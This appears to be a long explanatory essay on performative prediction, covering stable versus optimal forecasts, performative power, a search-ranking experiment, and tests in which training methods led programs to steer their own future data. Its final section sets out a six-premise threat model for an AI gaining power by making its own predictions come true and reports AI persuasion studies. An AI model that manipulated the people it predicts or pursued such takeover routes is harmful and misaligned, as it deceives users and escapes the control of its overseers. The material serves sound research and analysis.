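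A forecaster who only retrains never finds this opportunity. While the forecaster announces 0.6, 60% of banks fail, and a forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.40 on those data. The error would drop to 0.20 only after depositors reacted to the new forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this to separate learning, which fits a model to current conditions, from steering, which changes those conditions so that the model does better.

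In the three-depositor bank, the forecaster had a choice because several forecasts would have come true. Here only 0.6 would come true, but he can still choose a different forecast, and he will if he cares only about the size of his errors.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if people's reactions are weak enough. They make three assumptions.

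- The data are ε-sensitive to the model. Changing θ by some amount moves the distribution D(θ) by at most ε times that amount. The measure of movement is the "earth mover's distance", the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no event, it is simply the change in the event's probability.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex. On any fixed data, a graph of the loss against θ curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2.
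- The loss is β-jointly smooth. Its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β times any change in θ or in the data.

If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be less than 1. In the bank example ε is 0.5, which is why the distance halves each time.

If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. When the drivers all take the motorway unless the announced chance of a jam is at least one half, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that if the loss is not strongly convex, even very weak reactions can keep the forecasts swinging between extremes.

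The condition on ε also excludes many of the situations described earlier that leave the most room for influence. For the three-depositor bank, a small change in the announcement near 0.5 changes the chance of failure by 1.5 times as much, so ε is 1.5. If ε were below 1, there could be only one fixed point, so the theorem does not apply to a bank that would either survive or fail depending on what people expect. For the three-depositor bank, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both stable, and they are also both optimal because they have no error.

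A second theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal models. It assumes that the data are ε-sensitive, that the loss is γ-strongly convex, and that changing the data by some amount changes the loss by at most *L* times that amount. Every stable model then lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one. If people hardly react to the model, ε is small, so stable and optimal models are close together.

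For the bank with failure probability 0.3 + 0.5θ, *L* is 1 and the limit is 0.5. The stable forecast of 0.6 and the optimal forecast of 1 are 0.4 apart, so the theorem holds. But the limit is not much help here, because forecasts only run from 0 to 1 and it rules out only optimal forecasts below 0.1.

### When the only stable forecast is the worst one

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin, even though the loss is strongly convex. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears nothing that challenges his beliefs but may still be badly wrong.

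In their example, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ) times the squared distance of θ from zero, and the only stable point is at zero. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the coefficient is negative, so the risk is highest at zero. If ε is also less than γ/β, retraining is guaranteed to converge to zero. An engineer who followed the standard advice to retrain would then end up with the worst possible model and would see no sign of this in the data.

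The same thing can happen to the bank forecaster. The table compares three banks whose depositors differ in how strongly they react. Each bank has only one stable forecast, and retraining reaches it.

| Chance of failure after announcing θ | Stable forecast | Error of stable forecast | Optimal forecast | Chance of failure after optimal forecast | Error of optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
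| 0.48 + 0.2θ | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.239 |
| 0.3 + 0.5θ | 0.6 | 0.240 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 + 0.8θ | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.100 |

The forecaster gains almost nothing by exaggerating with the first bank, but with the third, 0.5 is the worst forecast he could announce. If he starts at 0, his error is only 0.10. He then sees that 10% of banks fail and corrects his forecast to 0.1, which raises his error to about 0.15. The next correction, to 0.18, raises it to about 0.19. Each correction is reasonable given the latest data, but repeated corrections lead him toward 0.5, where the error is highest. The theorem about distance doesn't help here, because it allows a gap of 0.8 and no forecast is more than 0.5 away from the stable one.

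The third bank also has two optimal forecasts. The forecaster gets the same low error whether he announces survival or ruin, and whichever he announces will probably happen.

Miller and colleagues found that below γ/2β, half the limit for retraining, a graph of performative risk against θ is bowl-shaped, provided a further condition holds, as it does for all three of these banks. A forecaster can then find the optimum by moving downhill in small steps. For squared error, γ/2β is 0.5. The second bank is exactly at this value, so its graph is a straight line. The third bank's depositors react so strongly that its graph is a dome, with its lowest points at the two ends, and a forecaster therefore does best by claiming to be certain.

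Strong reactions don't always have this effect. Miller and colleagues discuss forecasts of the margin in an election, where predicting a large win may discourage people from voting. Suppose that when the forecast is θ, a candidate's lead is 12 − 2θ percentage points, plus a random error that does not depend on θ. Retraining from 0 gives 12, then −12, then 36, with ever wider swings. But a forecaster who knows the formula can work out and announce 4, which is both stable and optimal. The forecast changes the expected result without making it any more or less predictable, so he can't reduce his error by exaggerating.

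### Forecasts that pass every test

Calibration is the usual standard for a probability forecast, and a stricter version requires forecasts to be right on average within many groups of cases. Perdomo proved that his randomising forecaster can meet the stricter standard even if people do not react smoothly. This matters in practice because institutions often act on fixed cutoffs, which break the smoothness assumption of the 2020 theorem. For example, a school might give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain figure.

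He also showed that such forecasts may be useless. In his example, an event's true chance is 0.01 higher than the announced chance if the announcement is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower otherwise. No single announcement is exactly right, so the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a figure very slightly above it. The event happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and about 49% of the time after the second, or about half the time overall. Any test that treats almost identical forecasts alike will find practically nothing wrong.

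Yet the expected error is about 0.25, practically the highest possible in this setting and no better than forecasting 50% for a coin toss. If the forecaster had announced 0 or 1, the event would have had a chance of 0.01 or 0.99, and his error would have been 0.01. Perdomo notes that someone looking at the randomising forecaster's record might think the forecasts were very good and had no influence on events.

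Standard methods tend to produce performative stability. Perdomo proved that, for yes-or-no events and squared error, a forecaster who passes the right set of tests is stable compared with a chosen group of rival models. Algorithms that keep correcting their calibration as results come in therefore lead to stability, and they reach optimality only by chance.

### Forecasts that nobody has issued

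A forecaster can check from his own records that he is at a stable point. If he announces 0.6 and 60% of the banks fail, he has no reason to retrain. But he can't learn from those records what would happen if he announced 1. They would look the same if 60% of the banks failed whatever he said. In that case, announcing 1 would raise his error to 0.40 instead of lowering it to 0.20. To find the optimal forecast, he has to know how people would react to forecasts he has never issued.

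He may be able to work this out from his earlier mistakes. On the way to 0.6 he announced 0, 0.3 and 0.45, and saw failure rates of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. These points lie on a straight line, and extending it to 1 gives a failure rate of 0.8. Retraining doesn't use the earlier points, because it fits each new forecast only to the latest data. Miller and colleagues propose a method that first estimates how the data respond to the model, and then looks for the model with the lowest estimated performative risk.

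Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar approach, in which engineers record past predictions and use them as another input for predicting outcomes. The predictions need to vary for reasons unrelated to the facts of each case, for instance because the engineers randomised some of them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the riskier banks failed because of the forecast or because they were riskier.

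Extending the line is still a guess, because depositors who react mildly to announcements of up to 0.6 might all panic at 0.9, or might dismiss a forecast of certain failure. The forecaster could find out by issuing extreme forecasts, but the experiment would cause some banks to fail. So to exploit his influence he has to predict how people will react, though not how the bank's loans will perform.

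### Best for whom?

The depositors would be best off if the forecaster announced 0, since the bank would then have only a 0.3 chance of failing. But announcing 0 would give him his highest error, 0.30. His interests and theirs are exactly opposed in this example, even though he has no stake in the bank and no wish to harm anyone.

Perdomo points out that the loss function can reward a particular outcome instead of accuracy. A short seller who wants the bank to fail would announce 1, just like the forecaster who only wants a low error, and nobody could tell from the announcement which of the two had made it. A regulator who wants the bank to survive would announce 0.

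Something similar happens when people can change their own data. Suppose a lender wants to lend to everyone with a true credit score of at least 60, and any applicant can raise his score by up to 10 points, at some cost, without becoming more likely to repay. A lender who anticipates this will set the cutoff at 70. Everyone with a true score of at least 60 can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes. But people with true scores between 60 and 70 must pay to inflate them to get loans they already deserved.

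Researchers call the cost to deserving applicants the social burden. The standard assumption is that every applicant knows the lender's rule and responds to it perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a finding by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that, within a broad class of assumptions about how people behave, this one leads to optimal rules with the highest social burden. A lender who overestimates how much applicants game the system may therefore make things harder for honest people.

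### The case for preferring stability

Optimality is usually what the person using the model wants, but there are good reasons to settle for stability. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that stability is easier to check because it is a property of one model on one set of data. Certifying an optimum requires comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce. The main methods for reaching stability also require only retraining, with no theory of how people react.

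A stable forecast is more useful to its readers too. A depositor who hears 0.6 from the stable forecaster can believe the figure. If she hears 1 from the optimal forecaster, she has to know how much he exaggerates.

But announcing the stable forecast of 0.6 makes the bank twice as likely to fail as announcing 0 would. Someone who retrains until the forecasts stop changing has still influenced the outcome, without considering whether that influence is good.

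Retraining may also be hard to do in practice. Each round needs a large new sample, and Kehrenberg and colleagues think this is feasible only when samples are easy to obtain, which usually means simulating people's reactions. Drivers may adjust to a new traffic forecast within hours, but borrowers can take years to adapt to a new lending rule.

The theorems are proven, but nobody knows how large the gap between stability and optimality usually is in practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responds to a whole range of models. Collecting one would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical, and it would cover only the models that someone had used. Most experiments instead combine a real dataset with an invented rule for how people react. In 2020, for example, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used credit records and assumed that applicants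 would adjust their figures according to a formula.

The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so they react to every forecast as if it were the first. This makes exaggerated forecasts look more accurate than they would be if people learned from experience. Suppose a forecaster announces a failure probability of 1 for many banks, and depositors notice that only 80% of them fail. If they start to treat his 1 as 0.8, the chance of failure drops to 0.7 and his error rises to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.24 he could have had by announcing 0.6. If they then treat it as 0.7, the chance drops to 0.65. As they keep learning, the chance approaches 0.6, the same as under the stable forecast, while his error approaches 0.40.

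Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by António Góis and colleagues (2024) that models this kind of loss of trust. The risk of losing trust gives a forecaster with a long career a reason to stay calibrated. But it does not restrain someone who needs people to believe him only once, because they would have no record of his exaggerating until after the bank had failed.

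## How far a predictor can steer the people it predicts

Steering, unlike learning, makes a forecast more accurate by changing what people do. Learning can include learning how people react to a forecast, as when the radio station found the one traffic-jam forecast that would turn out right. A forecaster starts to steer when he chooses a forecast for the behaviour it will produce.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects by splitting a model's performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then

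PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's error on today's data, which learning can reduce. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by people reacting to the new model. When the bank forecaster switched from announcing 0.6 to announcing 1, the first part rose by 0.16 but the part in brackets was −0.20, so his total error fell only because depositors reacted to his forecast.

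### A measure of the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let U be the people who use the firm's service, and F the set of changes the firm could make. Let z(u) describe what person u does now, and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the firm made change f. The firm's performative power is

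P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over everyone in U. For each possible change, one works out how far it would be expected to move each person's behaviour, and averages over all of them. The firm's power is the largest of these averages ("sup" means roughly the maximum).

Suppose a video site has three viewers, who watch cooking videos for 10, 20 and 30 minutes a day. Moving those videos down the page would cut their viewing by 2, 6 and 10 minutes, or 6 on average. Removing the videos would cut it by 20 minutes on average. The site's power over cooking viewing is therefore 20 minutes if it can remove videos, but 6 minutes if it can only reorder them.

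The measure captures how far people move, whether or not they move where the firm wants, so a firm that could only cause confusion might still score highly. The measure is also an average, so a firm that could ruin one user in a million would score close to zero.

### Who gains from steering

Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering the people it predicts. If the firm trains a model in the ordinary way, on data collected while any earlier model was in use, its performative risk will be at most 4*L*P above the lowest possible, where P is its performative power and *L* is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit. If P is 0.01 and *L* is 1, even perfect steering would lower the firm's performative risk by no more than 0.04.

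The theorem only sets an upper limit on what a firm can gain from its power, so a powerful firm may gain little or nothing. The bank forecaster who announces 0.6 has a power of 0.3, because he could cut the chance of failure from 0.6 to 0.3 by announcing 0. The theorem limits his gain to 1.2, but the error runs only from 0 to 1, so this doesn't restrict him. He actually gains 0.04. The election forecaster gained nothing by exaggerating, even though the predictions strongly affected the candidate's lead.

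Hardt and colleagues examined where a predictor's power comes from by modelling people who change their own data to get a favourable decision. Suppose there is only one lender, its loan is worth £500 to each applicant, and raising a credit score costs £50 a point. Applicants will pay for up to 10 points to get the loan. If they could borrow elsewhere on terms worth £300 to them, the lender's loan would be worth only £200 more, and they would pay for up to 4 points. If the alternative were just as good, the lender couldn't get them to raise their scores at all.

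A monopoly has the most power when it can treat each person differently. Under the single cutoff of 70 in the earlier lending example, only applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 took on the burden of raising their scores. If the lender can set each applicant's cutoff 10 points above their true score, every applicant has to raise their score by 10 points to qualify.

Competition can remove this power entirely. In the model, two lenders offer identical loans, and applicants choose the one with the lower cutoff. Each lender ends up with the lowest cutoff it can set without making a loss. A lender that raised its cutoff would lose its applicants to the other, so neither can change anyone's behaviour on its own, however much people value the loan. Applicants may still be spending money or effort to reach the existing cutoff.

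This result depends on the two loans being perfect substitutes and on the lenders not cooperating. Hardt and colleagues considered a market with many equal firms that share the same goal. As the number of firms grows, their models approach the performatively stable one, which fits the data it produces. If the firms collude, perhaps because they have the same owners, they have a monopoly's power and choose the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error of any model.

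### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results and demoting its rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The harm from the demotion depended partly on how many people click a result because of its position rather than its content.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without Google's help. They wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged search pages before the user saw them. For each new search, it randomly left the page alone or made one of several changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding advertisements. This took about 40 milliseconds, and users in a trial round showed no sign of noticing. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded the clicks of 85 people. The researchers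 discarded each person's first four days and any pages the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks.

| Change to the Google page | Share of its clicks that the demoted result lost |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | 44% (from 43% of all clicks to 24%) |
| First result moved down two places | More than half (a fall of 27 percentage points) |
| Second result moved down one place | 39% |
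| First result moved down one place, with a shopping box added | 53% |
| First result moved down one place, with advertisements and a shopping box added | 66% |

The last two figures come from the 3.2% of cases in which Google itself showed a shopping box. The researchers' extension could hide things but never added any, so they compared these pages with and without the box. The effect of position looked even larger on Bing, but only about 500 of the clicks were made there.

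Whichever result came first usually got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable, meaning that if a search engine put a result first because it predicted that result would be the most popular, the clicks would tend to prove it right. Relevance still mattered, because Google's own first choice drew more clicks in the top position than other results did when moved there. The clicks therefore reflected both what the search engine had learned about users' preferences and how its ranking steered them, and only an experiment could separate the two.

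The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample of searchers was not random. But the European Commission reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The experiment also measured only brief changes. If a search engine ranked results badly for months, people might scroll further or switch to another engine. The Commission's case file describes an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

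Experiments like this work less well when people react to one another. Someone's click on a search result has little effect on what a stranger clicks, so the effects on individual searches add up to the effect on everyone. But a bank depositor's decision depends on what she expects other depositors to do. Showing a worrying forecast to one randomly chosen depositor might change nothing, because she expects the others to keep their money in the bank, while showing it to all of them at once could start a run. An experiment that varied the forecast one depositor at a time could therefore find that the forecaster had almost no power, even if the forecast could bring down the bank when everyone saw it.

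### When accuracy rewards the wrong influence

Google had a commercial reason to favour its own service, but a program designed only for accuracy might also steer people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses two kinds of hospital model that show why this matters. One predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that staff can give them extra care. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may withdraw treatment from those it classes as hopeless.

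Suppose one model predicts an 80% risk of readmission for a group of patients, and another predicts an 80% risk of death for a second group. The first prediction prompts extra care that cuts readmissions from 80% to 30%, which raises that model's squared error from 0.16 to 0.46. In the second group, half the patients would have survived with treatment, but doctors withdraw it because of the prediction and every patient dies. That lowers the second model's error from 0.34 to 0.04, so a comparison based only on accuracy would favor the model that led to avoidable deaths.

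This doesn't mean that either model would learn to seek such results. In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, people at a company argue about whether a powerful prediction machine would start making self-fulfilling prophecies. There is a good case that it wouldn't, because standard training treats each outcome as given, as the bank forecaster who only retrained did. Such training discourages a manipulative prediction that doesn't fit the data, even if it would have made later outcomes easier to predict.

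However, a program can make self-fulfilling prophecies even if influencing people isn't one of its goals. It may need to predict events that depend on its own forecasts. An exact simulation of itself would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end, so it will probably use something cruder. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that the program's only information about itself might be that its predictions always seem to come true. It could then rate almost any forecast it considered as likely to be correct, because the forecast would be its own. A character in Demski's story points out that the forecasts might instead cycle, as they did for the motorway drivers.

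### How bad can a self-confirming prediction be?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a prediction that remains correct after people hear it may have nothing to do with what would have happened without it. He imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and is willing to give up to £2 million. The donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then changes the cheque to £1 less than the prediction. The only correct prediction is zero. If he instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to his limit, the only correct one is £2 million. The correct predictions would be the same if he added or subtracted only a penny.

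The example depends on the donor following the prediction almost exactly. Suppose he moves only halfway from £1 million to the predicted figure before subtracting his £1. The correct prediction is then £999,998, almost what he would have given anyway. If he moves 99% of the way, it is £999,900. A small push has an unlimited effect only when people's reactions are as large as the change in the forecast. At that point, retraining is also no longer guaranteed to settle.

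Armstrong accepts that donors rarely behave like this and that most real self-fulfilling predictions occur where events could already have gone either way. He worries more about predictions that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If it predicts zero, the owner may assume that disaster is coming and close the company. If it predicts £10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it. Either prediction could come true by prompting a decision the owner might not otherwise have considered.

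Predicting zero takes much less foresight than predicting £10 million. Almost any company can close, so a forecaster could predict zero while knowing very little about the business. The £10 million prediction can come true only if a suitable project exists and the owner finds it. Armstrong also doubts that a simple program would discover such a forecast, but he fears that it might learn to do so gradually, by first finding which ordinary forecasts people tend to fulfil.

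### Tests of hidden incentives

Whether training rewards steering depends on more than the goal engineers write down. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests of which training methods lead a program to change its own future data when doing so would improve its performance.

In the first test, the program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. If its predictions had no effect on the numbers, the best prediction would be zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number but removes all the error on the first, so it lowers the total error whenever the first number's variance is above 0.25.

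The second test was a game in which cooperating immediately lowered the program's reward by half a point but raised its reward in the next round by one point. The researchers trained the program to count only the current reward, so it was never supposed to cooperate. Cooperating meant that it was giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

| Training method | Did the program steer? |
|---|---|
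| Ordinary training on each round's result | Almost never, in either test |
| Population-based training | Often, in both tests, especially with many programs and frequent selection |
| An outer learning process that rewarded results over several rounds | Yes, in the game |
| The same outer process with only one round at a time | No |
| Q-learning that counted only the current reward | In three of five runs of the game, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time |

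Population-based training runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program learns only from its current results. But programs that happen to improve their own situation score better and are copied, so selection rewards steering even though the programs' own training does not.

Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Yang used for trading programs, failed for a different reason. The program usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also collecting the extra point for having cooperated in the previous round. It attributed that point to its current action. A program set to ignore the future can therefore still act as if the future mattered.

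Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that tried to predict which articles people would click. In the simulation, seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its subject, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Because of these built-in effects, readers changed even under ordinary training. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. It caused more change than ordinary training only in programs that were more than 60% accurate, and caused less change in programs below that level.

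These programs were tiny compared with today's language models, so the results show how steering can arise, not how common it is now. A language model first learns by predicting text that people have already written. Its predictions can't change that text, so this stage doesn't reward steering, but later training can. Krueger and colleagues warned that a system that learns from people's feedback may improve its score by changing their preferences. Developers now also train language models to complete long tasks, in which early actions are supposed to affect later ones. This training deliberately rewards long-term effects, whereas in 2020 that reward arose by accident through the selection of programs.

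### People who have bet on the outcome

People face the same incentive when they bet on an event they can influence. A footballer who has bet that he will get a yellow card can win by making a bad tackle. Prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events, create this incentive in many other parts of life. In October 2025 the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended a call with investors by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", because people had been betting on which words the company would use. Anyone who could have persuaded him to do this could have won a bet without knowing anything about Coinbase's business.

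### Remedies and their costs

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that a predictor should answer as if nobody would read its answer. To train it this way, its owners would keep a few randomly chosen predictions unread and score it only on those. Since nobody can react to an unread prediction, the predictor can't improve its score by influencing readers. If a bank has a 0.3 chance of failing when depositors see no forecast, the best unread forecast is 0.3.

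But the owners must then publish other forecasts made in the same way, and those will be wrong if people react to them. Announcing a 0.3 chance of failure raises the chance to 0.45. If the owners seal one forecast in a hundred, they also need 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 results for training, and some of the sealed ones may contain warnings that would have saved a bank. The method can also fail if published forecasts affect later sealed cases, for instance if depositors still remember last week's warning.

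Another approach is to stop the predictor from benefiting from its later effects. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every round, so that another program would benefit from any improvement it made. This "context swapping" cut steering to nearly normal levels in the two simple tests, though in some cases with few programs and frequent selection, the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the simulated news service. Using it on real people would also require several separate groups who behaved alike and did not influence one another. And a predictor can change outcomes even if its effects are never taken into account, as when the forecaster doubled a bank's chance of failure just by retraining until he reached 0.6.

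The owners could also make two forecasters compete by publishing the average of the two forecasts and paying each forecaster the other's error minus his own. If banks become easier to predict, both errors fall equally, so neither forecaster gains. For the same bank, each does best by forecasting 0.6 whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to exaggerate any longer. But the banks are still twice as likely to fail, and the payments don't protect against a forecaster who has also bet on a failure.

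Removing all influence would also remove the useful kind. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning system for drivers, which works by making its own predictions false. The hospital model that identifies patients for extra care does the same. Fybish and Susnjak describe an argument by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi that forecasters who try to cancel out their influence may lose the good it could do. He adds that if they instead choose predictions for their good effects, their values may shape the figures so much that people stop believing them.

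## Can influence replace foresight in an AI seeking power?

A forecaster who exaggerates only to lower his error doesn't care whether the bank survives. Some AI safety researchers worry about an AI system that would deliberately influence people to gain money, computers and authority, which would help it reach almost any goal. One reply is that no system, however intelligent, could plan its way to power, because the world is too hard to predict. Influence might weaken that reply, since anyone who can bring an event about has less need to predict it.

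### Why a takeover might be too hard to plan

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, recounts a kind of story people tell about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In these stories, a researcher talks to a system that its makers have sealed off from the world. Something the system says makes him use a slightly different tone with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that is too subtle for any human to follow and ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone.

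AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because some step is bound to involve chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecast soon fails unless the forecaster measured that state almost perfectly. Nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, except by quoting averages for the time of year. More intelligence would not help much, because the forecaster would still lack the necessary information.

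Human brains may have the same property. AI Impacts says that chaos in neurons typically makes a detailed simulation diverge from the real brain in less than a second. If so, an AI system couldn't test its arguments on an exact copy of someone and pick the one that worked. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as everyone else does. These rules can be good, and AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable, but it suspects that there is a fairly low limit to how much people can be manipulated.

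The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that superior intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because the best possible forecast comes closer to a simple rule of thumb the further ahead it looks. They imagine a firm run by an AI system competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the first would have much of an advantage. As evidence they cite Swedish army test scores, on which the heads of large companies averaged 6.7, below the doctors' 7.4. They are also sceptical about manipulation, pointing out that an adult's greater intelligence is of limited use in getting a child to give up a toy.

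AI Impacts finds this only partly convincing. Companies may choose leaders for other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the Swedish scores. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and a superintelligence could do better at those. So chaos may make its advantage smaller than expected but not eliminate it.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, questions whether an AI system could rapidly improve its predictions by rewriting its own code. He models prediction with Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

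P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

A system can apply this rule more accurately until it makes no errors, and it can calculate faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs, P(H), without evidence. Any further improvement requires better data, which it has to get from the outside world. For example, it cannot calculate what a bank's depositors intend to do if nobody has recorded anything about them.

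Benthall admits that his argument is not decisive. AI companies already supply their systems with new hardware and data, so a system does not have to improve alone. But the argument suggests that a system trying to gain power would need access to the world before it could predict it well.

It is also unclear how close people already are to the limit of what anyone can predict. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study in which betting markets predicted sports results and film revenues only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models did. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, takes this as a sign that the limit is near. The post argues in reply that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict by keeping teams evenly matched. On a set of mostly geopolitical questions, skilled forecasters beat guesswork by about three times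 as much as the markets did in sport. The post's informed guess is that there is about a 70% chance AI will eventually forecast far better than the best humans.

### Steering what nobody can predict

Pinball is AI Impacts' example of a game that nobody can plan, because after a few bounces the ball could be almost anywhere. Yet skilled players do very well by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it to them, so they rarely need to predict more than a second or two of easy motion. Control can even work without prediction. If a motor shakes the pivot of an upside-down pendulum up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright.

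Steering a chaotic system requires very precise knowledge of its starting state, because measurement errors grow as fast as the effects of a push. Some people overlook this when they argue that chaos makes a system easier to steer because a tiny push eventually has a large effect. Suppose each bounce multiplies any difference in a pinball's position by five. After four bounces, a nudge of 0.01 mm moves the ball by about 6 mm, but an error of 0.01 mm in measuring its position also grows to about 6 mm. To place the ball within 5 mm of a target after four bounces, a player must know its starting position to within 0.008 mm. The story about the tone of voice fails for the same reason, since the AI system would need impossibly precise knowledge of everyone involved.

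If the player can correct the ball's path before every bounce, she only has to know its position to within 1 mm, but she has to make larger nudges and stay at the table. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their actions daily. Frequent influence can therefore replace long-range foresight, though it makes whoever uses it easier to notice. Other people may also be pushing the system back, as central banks do.

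Bank runs are easier to steer than pinballs because misjudging depositors' expectations matters only near the tipping point. Someone who knows that expectations are well past that point doesn't need to know exactly how far.

### The argument in six premises

The argument from reflexivity applies this idea to power. The actor in it could be an AI system, a person or a government.

1. Some important outcomes depend on what people expect each other to do.
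2. Some of these situations are fragile, so a change in expectations would change the outcome.
3. The actor can change those expectations.
4. The outcome the actor is aiming for would sustain itself once people expected it.
5. Defenders cannot remove the fragility in time.
6. The actor can combine steps like this into lasting control.

If all six premises are true, the actor can gain power by repeatedly making its own predictions come true, and needs some foresight but less than the sceptics assume. The first five premises are enough for a single upheaval, such as the fall of a currency, but turning upheavals into a takeover also requires the sixth.

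Bank runs and currency attacks support the first premise well. Expectations can't build weapons, power stations or chip factories, but they can decide who controls them, because the people running them often follow whoever they expect others to follow. During a coup, an officer may care less about which side is right than about which side the other officers will join. This partly answers the objection that lasting power depends more on physical things, which work the same way whatever people believe.

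Even if the second premise is true, an actor needs foresight to use it, because it has to find a fragile target. If Krugman is right that most currency pegs are fragile only briefly, the actor also has to be looking at the right time. Short sellers bet against Silicon Valley Bank for almost a year before its depositors ran, and many weaker banks never had a run.

However, the actor mostly needs knowledge of the present. An AI system could read the accounts of every bank in a country each morning, which is easier than predicting the next decade. It might not need to be sure of success, either. Soros's team would have been right to sell sterling even with a 1 in 16 chance of success, because they risked only a small loss. An AI system would need much better odds if a failed attempt would lead people to shut it down.

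### Can AI change what people expect?

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with either a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

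The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
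| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a dishonest persuader would lose little by using falsehoods.

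In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision. This fading would not save a bank that can fail in a day, but it matters to anyone who needs people's support for years.

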